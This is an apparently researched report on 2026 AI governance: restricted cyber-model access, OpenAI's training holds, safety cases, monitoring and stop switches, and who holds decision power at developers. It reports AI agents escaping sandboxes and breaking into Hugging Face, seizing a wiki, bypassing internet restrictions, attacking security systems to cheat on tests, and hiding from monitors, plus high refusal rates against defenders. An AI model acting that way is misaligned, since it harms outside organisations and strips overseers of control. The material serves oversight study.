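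Astra's monitors can interrupt work that has nothing to do with cybersecurity, especially when the model runs a long task on its own. The user may be able to review the paused action and continue in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but a task run through the API stops. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders were already frustrated before Astra, and that many faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged Astra's limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

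### Vetting and shared credentials

Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners partly by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Daybreak accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, requires legal attestations, limits what they may do and monitors their accounts.

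An identity check can establish who an applicant is, but not what she will do with an exploit six months later. Even an organization that badly needs the model, such as a water company, may employ someone who would misuse it. Most of the protection therefore has to come after approval, from monitoring and the threat of losing access.

Stolen or shared credentials are a more ordinary problem. From 1 September, OpenAI required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, small physical devices that a user needs to log in. A thief with only a password can't log in, and lending an account to someone in another city is harder. But an approved user can still log in for a colleague or pass on the answers, and malware on her computer might take over a session after she has logged in.

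Restricted access may already have failed once. According to a 2026 VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous AI days after its launch. The headline alone doesn't establish how the group got in or what it did.

Catching misuse after users log in depends on records. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. In September, it announced a replacement for business customers that stores the data in the customer's own cloud and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The new arrangement protects confidential work, but an employee's colleagues may be the first to examine the evidence if she shares her login.

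Another approach is to give users a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a particular output, such as a list of flaws or suggested repairs. A stolen login to such a product is much less useful than a login to the model itself, because the thief can't ask for an exploit. It would still be useful if the thief could scan code that many other organisations use. Anthropic intends its own scanning product for code that the customer owns.

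### The defenders' head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time. By 22 May, partners had used it to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Results came much more slowly for open-source software, which anyone may use and modify and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview estimated that they contained 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75,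 or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

These figures are early, and many of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before disclosure. But they show that finding flaws sooner doesn't guarantee fixing them sooner. A well-staffed company can use early access to make its software safer within weeks, while a volunteer project may only end up with more flaws to fix. Users must also install each repair before it protects them.

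The length of the head start is uncertain. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in making Glasswing look urgent, but its forecast doesn't look too short, since OpenAI released Astra, with safeguards, in September. Neither the forecast nor the release establishes when attackers had comparable tools.

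Later evidence from Europe suggests that AI models can find software flaws with few false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a November review of 27 software projects by two European Union security bodies, using models from OpenAI and others. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. In Poland, the national cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. The team confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed, so in this case the models helped defenders catch up with attackers.

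Waiting for access can use up much of the head start. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, about two months after Glasswing began, and still lacked clear guidance from the White House. The public already had Fable 5 by then.

### Who gets left out

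Selective access gives AI companies influence over competition in the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Attackers can also target a small hospital, which may not have the staff to lobby, the lawyers to negotiate terms or the security department to pass an inspection that a large firm has.

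Axios also pointed out that restricting access lets the companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Anthropic's prices are some evidence against a purely commercial motive. Approved customers paid the same for the restricted Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, and less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Early access can still win loyal customers, though.

The developers reply that protecting widely used software also protects its small users. If Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, even if they could not have joined Glasswing. Anthropic also offered organisations securing open-source software $35 million in credits for free use of its models. OpenAI has given access to government defenders in France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine. Both companies let security firms build restricted models into products for others, OpenAI through a programme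 for approved partners.

This answer works well for shared software but less well for an organisation's own network, which a browser update won't fix. A small organisation can buy protection from a security firm with access, but that leaves the firm with the advantage Axios described. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After its June expansion, Glasswing had still reached well under 1% of that number.

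Access has widened since then. In October, Interact Software's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) announced that the company's security team had access to Mythos 5.1 for approved defensive work. Interact makes internal websites for companies and isn't part of critical national infrastructure. Its acceptance suggests that the programme had expanded beyond the largest firms, although one company's press release can't show how many small applicants were refused.

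### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can still withdraw a model while it stays on hosted servers. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government directive, and later restored it.

The developer has no such control over downloaded weights. Deleting the official file doesn't affect existing copies. A licence may let the developer sue people who misuse the model, if it can identify them. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

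Publishing a model's weights also removes the classifiers and account monitoring, which run on the developer's servers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so publishing the weights of the public version would also publish those of the restricted one.

An invented example shows why this should change the decision. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it is worth 100 units if it is safe. If it is dangerous, the developer can withdraw a hosted model after 50 units of harm, but published weights would cause 1,000. Waiting six months would lose 10 units but reveal any danger in time to cancel the release.

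| Choice | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85 | 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85 |

The developer should release the hosted version now but wait to publish the weights, even though the model and the doubts about it are the same in both cases. Publishing the weights immediately still has a positive expected value, so a developer that only asks whether benefits exceed risks could make the wrong choice. The example may overstate the value of waiting, because six months of hosted use may not reveal what people could do by retraining the model.

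Meta, which has published the weights of many models, argues that openness lets outsiders inspect a model and judge its abilities for themselves. Its framework requires safeguards suited to how it plans to release a model, and an updated risk report when a hosted model becomes open. Applied strictly, the first requirement means that a classifier on Meta's servers can't count towards making an open release safe.

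Hosted release isn't perfectly reversible either. A competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, and the new model retains what it learned even after the original is withdrawn. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to do this, often through thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, it blocked one known way of extracting the model's reasoning by preventing new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while leaving the record of that reasoning in place.

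## Gates on training runs and internal use

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it, and vetting outside users doesn't prevent that. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's rules for customers and releases didn't apply to the agents because they were running inside the company. OpenAI responded by halting parts of its training that summer and again in September, and by adding gates before training and internal use.

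### Why a release gate comes too late

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI expected them to stay in a sandbox, an isolated software environment for running risky code. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do.

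OpenAI later tested the safeguards its customer products had at the time and concluded they would have prevented the break-in. The company ran this test itself, already knowing how the attack had gone, but the conclusion is plausible. Developers remove refusals when measuring a model's abilities, so the least restrained version of a model is usually the one inside the company.

Training can be risky too, because models now act while they learn. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks involve running code or searching for information. A model may learn to get high scores by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. During training, the developer has also had little chance to find out what else the model has learned.

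Internal use brings different risks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. A model with that access could leak confidential data without leaving a sandbox.

Releases are public, but outsiders usually learn about a training run from the developer or from someone it has harmed. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes a case from spring 2026 in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it, and the public found out from Reuters in September. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it didn't amount to a security incident. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents,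 according to Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

### What a training gate can control

The simplest gate is permission to start a training run. A developer can limit the run's size and train a smaller version first. But the smaller version is informative only if it behaves like the larger one, and OpenAI expects new complexity at each level of capability.

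A gate can also restrict what the model can access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of the web, so they can practise searching and browsing without touching live sites. Restricting access limits the damage from bad behaviour even if nobody predicted it, but the restriction has to hold against a model that may be very good at finding flaws in it.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and can require tests on each copy before training continues. Good results from an earlier model don't show that its successor will do as well. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Yet GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor that OpenAI shelved in September, did worse than Astra on alignment,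 meaning how reliably a model behaves as people intend. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on that result in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

A developer can put a gate before internal use and decide which staff may use the model, with which tools and under what monitoring.

OpenAI's policy applied its strictest rules on development only to models at the Critical level. As of July, OpenAI had not designated any model Critical, so those rules did not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

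### OpenAI's holds

OpenAI's holds overlapped, and each covered different work.

| Date | Work on hold | Work outside the hold | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, right after the incident | Running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Running models without those abilities | A more restricted way to run code, then a check of each job |
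| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Other models and other kinds of research | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra work that met them | Moving each job to a secure environment, with safety research first |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements |
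| Late September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Less capable models | Closing the security gap and further attack testing |

The August details come mostly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company gave no start date for the two-week pause, which appears to have ended before outsiders heard of it. The post describes a pause in RL and doesn't mention pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text. Axios reported that OpenAI viewed the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach.

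It is unclear whether the large run had already begun. OpenAI called the run "planned" on 18 August but wrote on 1 September that it had "restarted" it. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold after the large one went ahead, so size can't have been the only consideration.

On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to halt all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model to produce output. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes two conditions for restarting. OpenAI had to confirm it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, or attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI also decided never to resume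 training the model involved.

IT之家 reports that this stop lasted 11 days, which matches the time from the incident to the restart on 1 October. The wider halt must have been shorter, because OpenAI decided on it after stopping the first run. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) dates OpenAI's report on the incident to 25 September, so the wider halt probably lasted at least six days. GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the paused models, which shows how much the halt's scope depended on the phrase "most capable".

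OpenAI set the conditions for ending each hold and judged whether it had met them. Before the October restart, it had teams of its own agents attack its research environments. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But according to Business Standard, the agents also found flaws in almost every service still connected to the outside, and these flaws gave them limited internet access. The two findings are compatible, but the first would be too reassuring on its own.

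OpenAI has fixed many of the flaws. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the research groups METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several more vulnerabilities. They also warned that they hadn't verified every fix, Diario TI reports. OpenAI will continue to train frontier models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't described those safeguards.

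### Anthropic's narrower pause

In August, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments. An environment is the set of tasks, tools and simulated computers with which a model is trained during RL. A developer that pauses only certain environments can keep training the same model on safer tasks. OpenAI's September halt instead covered its most capable models, regardless of the task.

The narrower pause disrupts less work and makes sense if the danger comes from particular tools or tasks, but it depends on the developer correctly identifying which environments are risky. The September incident at OpenAI happened during a search exercise about a blog post's author, which few people would have identified as a hacking risk.

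According to InfoCom, Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy on 23 October. OpenAI may still have acted first, because its agent was already supposed to be offline on 20 September.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training. Nuclear power and aviation have used such documents for much longer, and OpenAI called matching their rigour an aspiration.

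The proposal asks for evidence on alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague who did not write the safety case writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the training team must reply. Several senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The company also needs a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a flaw that undermines the argument. Developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains. Otherwise the problem could continue after the run that caused it has ended.

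The Indian Express adds that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of recognition that blocks the run. It also says automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors that rely on that reasoning would become less useful.

The developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, wants to continue an RL run for another month, with Heron writing code and searching an offline copy of the web. The main claim is that this run, in this environment and with these monitors, is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company. That claim might rest on three smaller ones.

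| Claim | Evidence | Reviewer | What would reopen the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron can't reach the live internet | Sustained attempts by strong models to get out, and proof of repairs | Security staff outside the training team | A new flaw in any service Heron can reach |
| If Heron gets out, staff will stop it within 30 minutes | Surprise drills, some at night, and replays of past incidents | An outside assessor who chooses when to hold the drills | An alert that staff handle too slowly |
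| Training hasn't rewarded Heron for breaking restrictions | Checks of the tasks, the scores and a sample of Heron's attempts | A researcher with no stake in the run | Better behaviour when Heron thinks it is being tested |

OpenAI already had a safety case of some kind on 20 September. It assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection didn't lead to a quick stop. OpenAI's grader had also correctly penalised the behaviour, so the third claim in the table could be true and still not be enough.

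Reviewers should be especially careful about multiplying probabilities, because the failures may not be independent. Suppose Heron has a 1% chance of escaping during the month and the monitors miss 5% of escapes in tests. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 1 in 2,000. But a model capable of escaping may also be good at hiding. If the monitors would miss half of real escapes, the chance is 1 in 200. OpenAI's red-teaming sensibly addressed this problem by looking for escape routes that an agent could use while concealing itself.

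The outside assessors who started work at OpenAI in November will examine similar claims. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the four that Apollo Research will study:

- Training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

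Apollo's six-person team has four months for its study. ITPro reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run. This work could improve future safety cases, but a four-month study is too slow to help decide whether a run should continue next week.

### Three stages and a stop switch

The September guidelines covered only RL training. On 18 November, OpenAI described a fuller process with three stages: research in sandboxed environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet know whether the model is well aligned. It relies more on alignment and controls in the surrounding software once staff begin using the model for real work.

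Requiring a separate review before internal deployment improves on a policy focused mainly on release, but the review's strength depends on who conducts it. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to bringing every model before the group.

OpenAI has also built some of the enforcement into its software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November. Every research job that runs a model as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each time the job requests output from the model, Control Room checks that the job still has permission. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop a job, the model can no longer produce output for it. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests.

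That is much better than depending on each research team to build its own stop switch. But in September, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order to stop. The monitors flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. The run should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, people were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it.

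Since August, OpenAI's rules have given staff 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity. If the September alert had that priority, staff took five times as long as the rule allowed. The later proposal to pause runs automatically when nobody acknowledges an alert wouldn't have helped, because someone had acknowledged this one. A safer default would stop the run after 30 minutes unless a named person decides to let it continue.

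The monitoring still seems worth having. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors in place, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time even for a response as slow as September's. But OpenAI developed these monitors after studying the incident, so a replay can't show how well they would catch a different one.

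### Costs and displaced work

OpenAI says its security work caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Chips reserved for a paused run cost money even if they sit idle. A pause also delays later models that would have built on the result.

The monitoring overhead of about 20% applies only to the inference computing that OpenAI monitors. If a training run uses 60% of its computing power to let the model attempt tasks, and the developer monitors every attempt, monitoring adds 20% of 60%, or 12%, to the run's total. With the same chips, a 50-day run would take 56 days. Three such runs would take 18 extra days in total, longer than the two-week pause in August. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company won't pass these costs directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's own managers will then have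 to absorb the costs, and may be tempted to monitor less.

Full isolation would be even more burdensome. InfoCom reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. As a less burdensome compromise, OpenAI took the models offline but kept some outside connections so staff could run and monitor experiments. Its red-teaming agents found many flaws in those connections.

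A developer can make a pause less expensive by giving the idle chips and staff other work, but the pause may then slow scaling less. If the pause lasts *t* days and the other work makes a fraction *r* of the progress towards the next model that the paused work would have made, the pause delays that model by roughly *t*(1 − *r*) days. For example, a 14-day pause with *r* at 40% causes a delay of about 8.4 days, and the delay approaches zero as *r* approaches 100%.

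The public evidence doesn't show what *r* was for OpenAI. Smaller runs continued in August, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it first restricted internal work on the model. But OpenAI did delay the large run, and it used a vast amount of computing power to attack its own defences. To estimate the delay, outsiders would need records of how the company used its chips before, during and after each hold.

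If the aim is to keep a model from running in an unsafe environment, moving its work to a safer one is fine. OpenAI did this when it transferred Astra jobs to stricter environments. The danger is that work moves to models below the monitoring cut-off. In August, OpenAI required its new monitoring for RL and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company therefore still has to estimate a model's ability correctly before deciding how closely to monitor it, and it got that estimate wrong in July.

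## Who decides inside the developer

The staff who test a model usually know most about its dangers, but few of them can stop it. They pass their findings to someone more senior, who may also be responsible for launch dates and revenue. Stelling and colleagues found that company safety frameworks often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

### Four decision chains

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can go ahead without waiting for the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI wrote these rules before a restructuring in October 2025 left it with two boards, so it is unclear which board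 can now reverse decisions.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, refers to this chain for deployment decisions. It also gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for EU purposes. The guidelines that OpenAI proposed in September would create a separate chain for large training runs. According to thezvi, the senior leaders with a veto would be the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management.

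Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer, a staff member in charge of making the policy work, had to approve the training and deployment decisions it covered. Before releasing a model, the two had to send their decision and the evidence behind it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy had no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Stelling and colleagues found no post similar to the officer's documented at any of the other eleven companies they assessed. But in 2024 Anthropic gave the job to an insider, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

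Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its February 2025 framework sent plans for dealing with a dangerous model to "appropriate" governance bodies and listed three internal councils as examples. The September 2025 version extended safety reviews from external launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Neither version named a person to make the final decision.

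At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's risk level. One passage of Meta's framework lets either of them approve a deployment or ask for more tests and safeguards, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. So the director can probably delay a model but can't release one alone. The director also reports to the Chief AI Officer, who controls the staff, money and computing power for this work.

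| Developer and date of rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who must be told | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board, and its safety committee for releases | The safety committee; staff can request a summary | Yes, for Critical models; the September guidelines would add frontier RL runs |
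| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who prepare the capability report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The board and the trust, before a release | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Safety staff | Internal councils | Not specified | Governments, in some cases, as an aim | Partly, through reviews of some internal use |
| Meta, second version | Research, product and review teams | Chief AI Officer, in some cases the director | Not specified beyond board oversight | The public, through a report; authorities "as appropriate" | Yes, for Critical models |

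### Advising, delaying, stopping and dismissing

A body may be able to advise but not delay, or to dismiss the chief executive but have no direct say over a model. The next table lists these rights separately. It omits chief executives, who can delay or stop almost anything their companies do.

| Body | Advise | Delay a model | Stop a model | Dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | Only if leaders choose to wait | No | No |
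| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes, before release | No |
| Board of OpenAI's business | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Through its committee | Through its committee | Indirectly, by replacing the business's directors |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | On paper | No |
| Anthropic's board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
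| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | No | No | Indirectly, by electing directors |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | On paper | No |
| Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes | Yes, by asking for more tests | Unclear | No |
| Meta's Chief AI Officer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta's board | Yes | Yes | Yes | In law |

The entries for company boards are based mostly on ordinary company law, under which directors can overrule the managers they appoint. This power is weaker than usual at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has a similar arrangement with Google's two founders.

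Dismissing the chief executive is also a poor way to stop a single launch. A board that objects to one model would have to remove the person running the whole company, and the removal may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. The threat of dismissal may still persuade a chief executive to listen, particularly if the directors rarely use it.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

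OpenAI's safety committee began as an advisory body. When the board created it in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) named Altman, the chief executive, as one of its four leaders and asked it to make recommendations to the full board. Altman could therefore help advise the board on his own decisions. He left the committee that September. By the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing a committee that could delay a release until the company had resolved its safety concerns.

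The right to stop a release came with the restructuring. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed the plan for a year and obtained undertakings in exchange for not opposing it. Delaware's attorney general published a summary of the main terms in October 2025:

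- The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety practices in both development and deployment.
- It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, whose meetings the chair may attend as an observer.
- On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.

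These terms are harder to weaken than a company policy, because OpenAI can't rewrite a promise to two public officials by itself. They also let the committee stop a model over a danger that no threshold covers.

The committee's power to halt refers to releases, though, and OpenAI's worst failures of 2026 happened during training and testing. The committee might argue that pausing a training run is a safety measure it can require, but managers could read the wording differently. There is also a conflict of interest, since the Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI Group and Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

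Enforcement depends on the attorneys general. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a culture that he said put growth ahead of safety. ITPro links the suit to 80 incidents in which he alleges a loss of control, and doesn't mention the committee. The suit suggests that Bonta is willing to take OpenAI to court, but it hasn't tested the undertakings.

### Electing directors is slower than a veto

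The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The number they can elect rises over time to a majority of the board. Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain major corporate changes, and version 2.2 of its scaling policy required it to consult the trust about amendments.

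None of these powers lets the trustees veto a model, whereas OpenAI's committee could halt a launch with a single decision. If the trustees learned on Monday that Anthropic would launch a dangerous model on Friday, they could urge the chief executive and directors to delay it. If that failed, they could replace the directors they elected, but the new directors would then have to read the evidence, call a meeting, win a majority and order the chief executive to stop. The trustees couldn't tell them how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company, not to whoever elected them.

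However, the trust's power is broader than a veto, which affects only the model in question. A board majority chooses the chief executive and approves the budget and the safety policy. Managers who know that the trust selects their board may take the trustees' worries seriously long before any launch. This arrangement is better suited to countering a gradual decline in standards than to handling an emergency. But sufficiently large shareholder majorities can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

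### A veto without evidence

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority often belongs to whoever has the information, so a person with the right to decide can have little control over the decision.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose a project. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and some would be disastrous. The superior finds out which project suits her best with probability *E*, and the subordinate finds out which suits him best with probability *e*. If the superior knows, she chooses. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his recommendation, provided their interests overlap enough, because choosing blindly is too risky. The subordinate therefore has real authority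 with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*.

The superior has the formal right to decide in every case. But if *E* is 20% and *e* is 90%, the subordinate controls 72% of decisions and the superior 20%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and they do nothing.

A board can always refuse a launch, but refusing blindly is expensive. Suppose managers recommend 19 launches. Eighteen of the models are sound, and one has a serious flaw that the managers' report plays down, but the board can't tell which. If each unnecessary hold costs $200 million, refusing all 19 would waste $3.6 billion on the sound models, so most boards would approve them all and let the flawed one through. If directors could question the testers themselves, and this exposed the flaw half the time, they could stop the flawed model in those cases without holding any of the others.

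OpenAI's policy entitles the safety committee to reports and information from the company's leaders, whose decisions the committee is supposed to check. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with safety and security staff, and the committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released in 2024. Directors must be able to understand this information, too. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano, who recently joined the committee, founded the Alignment Research Center and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

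The quality of the evidence depends on the people who produce it, and OpenAI has reorganised them repeatedly. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that the safety department then moved under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would involve safety engineers in design and launch decisions much earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the preparedness team is the third safety group OpenAI has broken up, after superalignment and AGI readiness.

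Chen's argument has some merit, since engineers who join a project early can fix problems that a separate team would discover only at the end. But after the move, bad news about a model may also pass through a manager who is responsible for building it. The committee kept its formal powers, though they may have become harder to use.

During training, people much lower in the company can hold the real authority. No board could meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to clear a serious alert. Directors can decide in advance who has the power to stop a run and check afterwards whether that person used it.

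### Giving directors their own evidence

The simplest remedy is to let directors speak to the people who ran the tests without managers present. The directors should choose whom to call, because managers could otherwise send only the staff who agree with them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates have less reason to find things out if their superiors investigate everything, since someone will probably overrule them. A safety committee might therefore do better to look closely at a few important decisions than to repeat every test.

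An independent budget would let directors pay for tests that managers don't want. At OpenAI, the leaders who make launch decisions also decide the resources for safety work. US law already requires a listed company to pay for the advisers that its board's audit committee chooses. Boards could give safety committees the same right to hire advisers at the company's expense, including outside testers. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own rules.

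Written dissent helps if it reaches someone who can act on it. If OpenAI's safety committee received the dissent reports on training runs unedited, it would know where the experts disagreed before it approved anything, and managers couldn't later claim that nobody had raised the problem. Original records help for the same reason, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a recommendation to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter.

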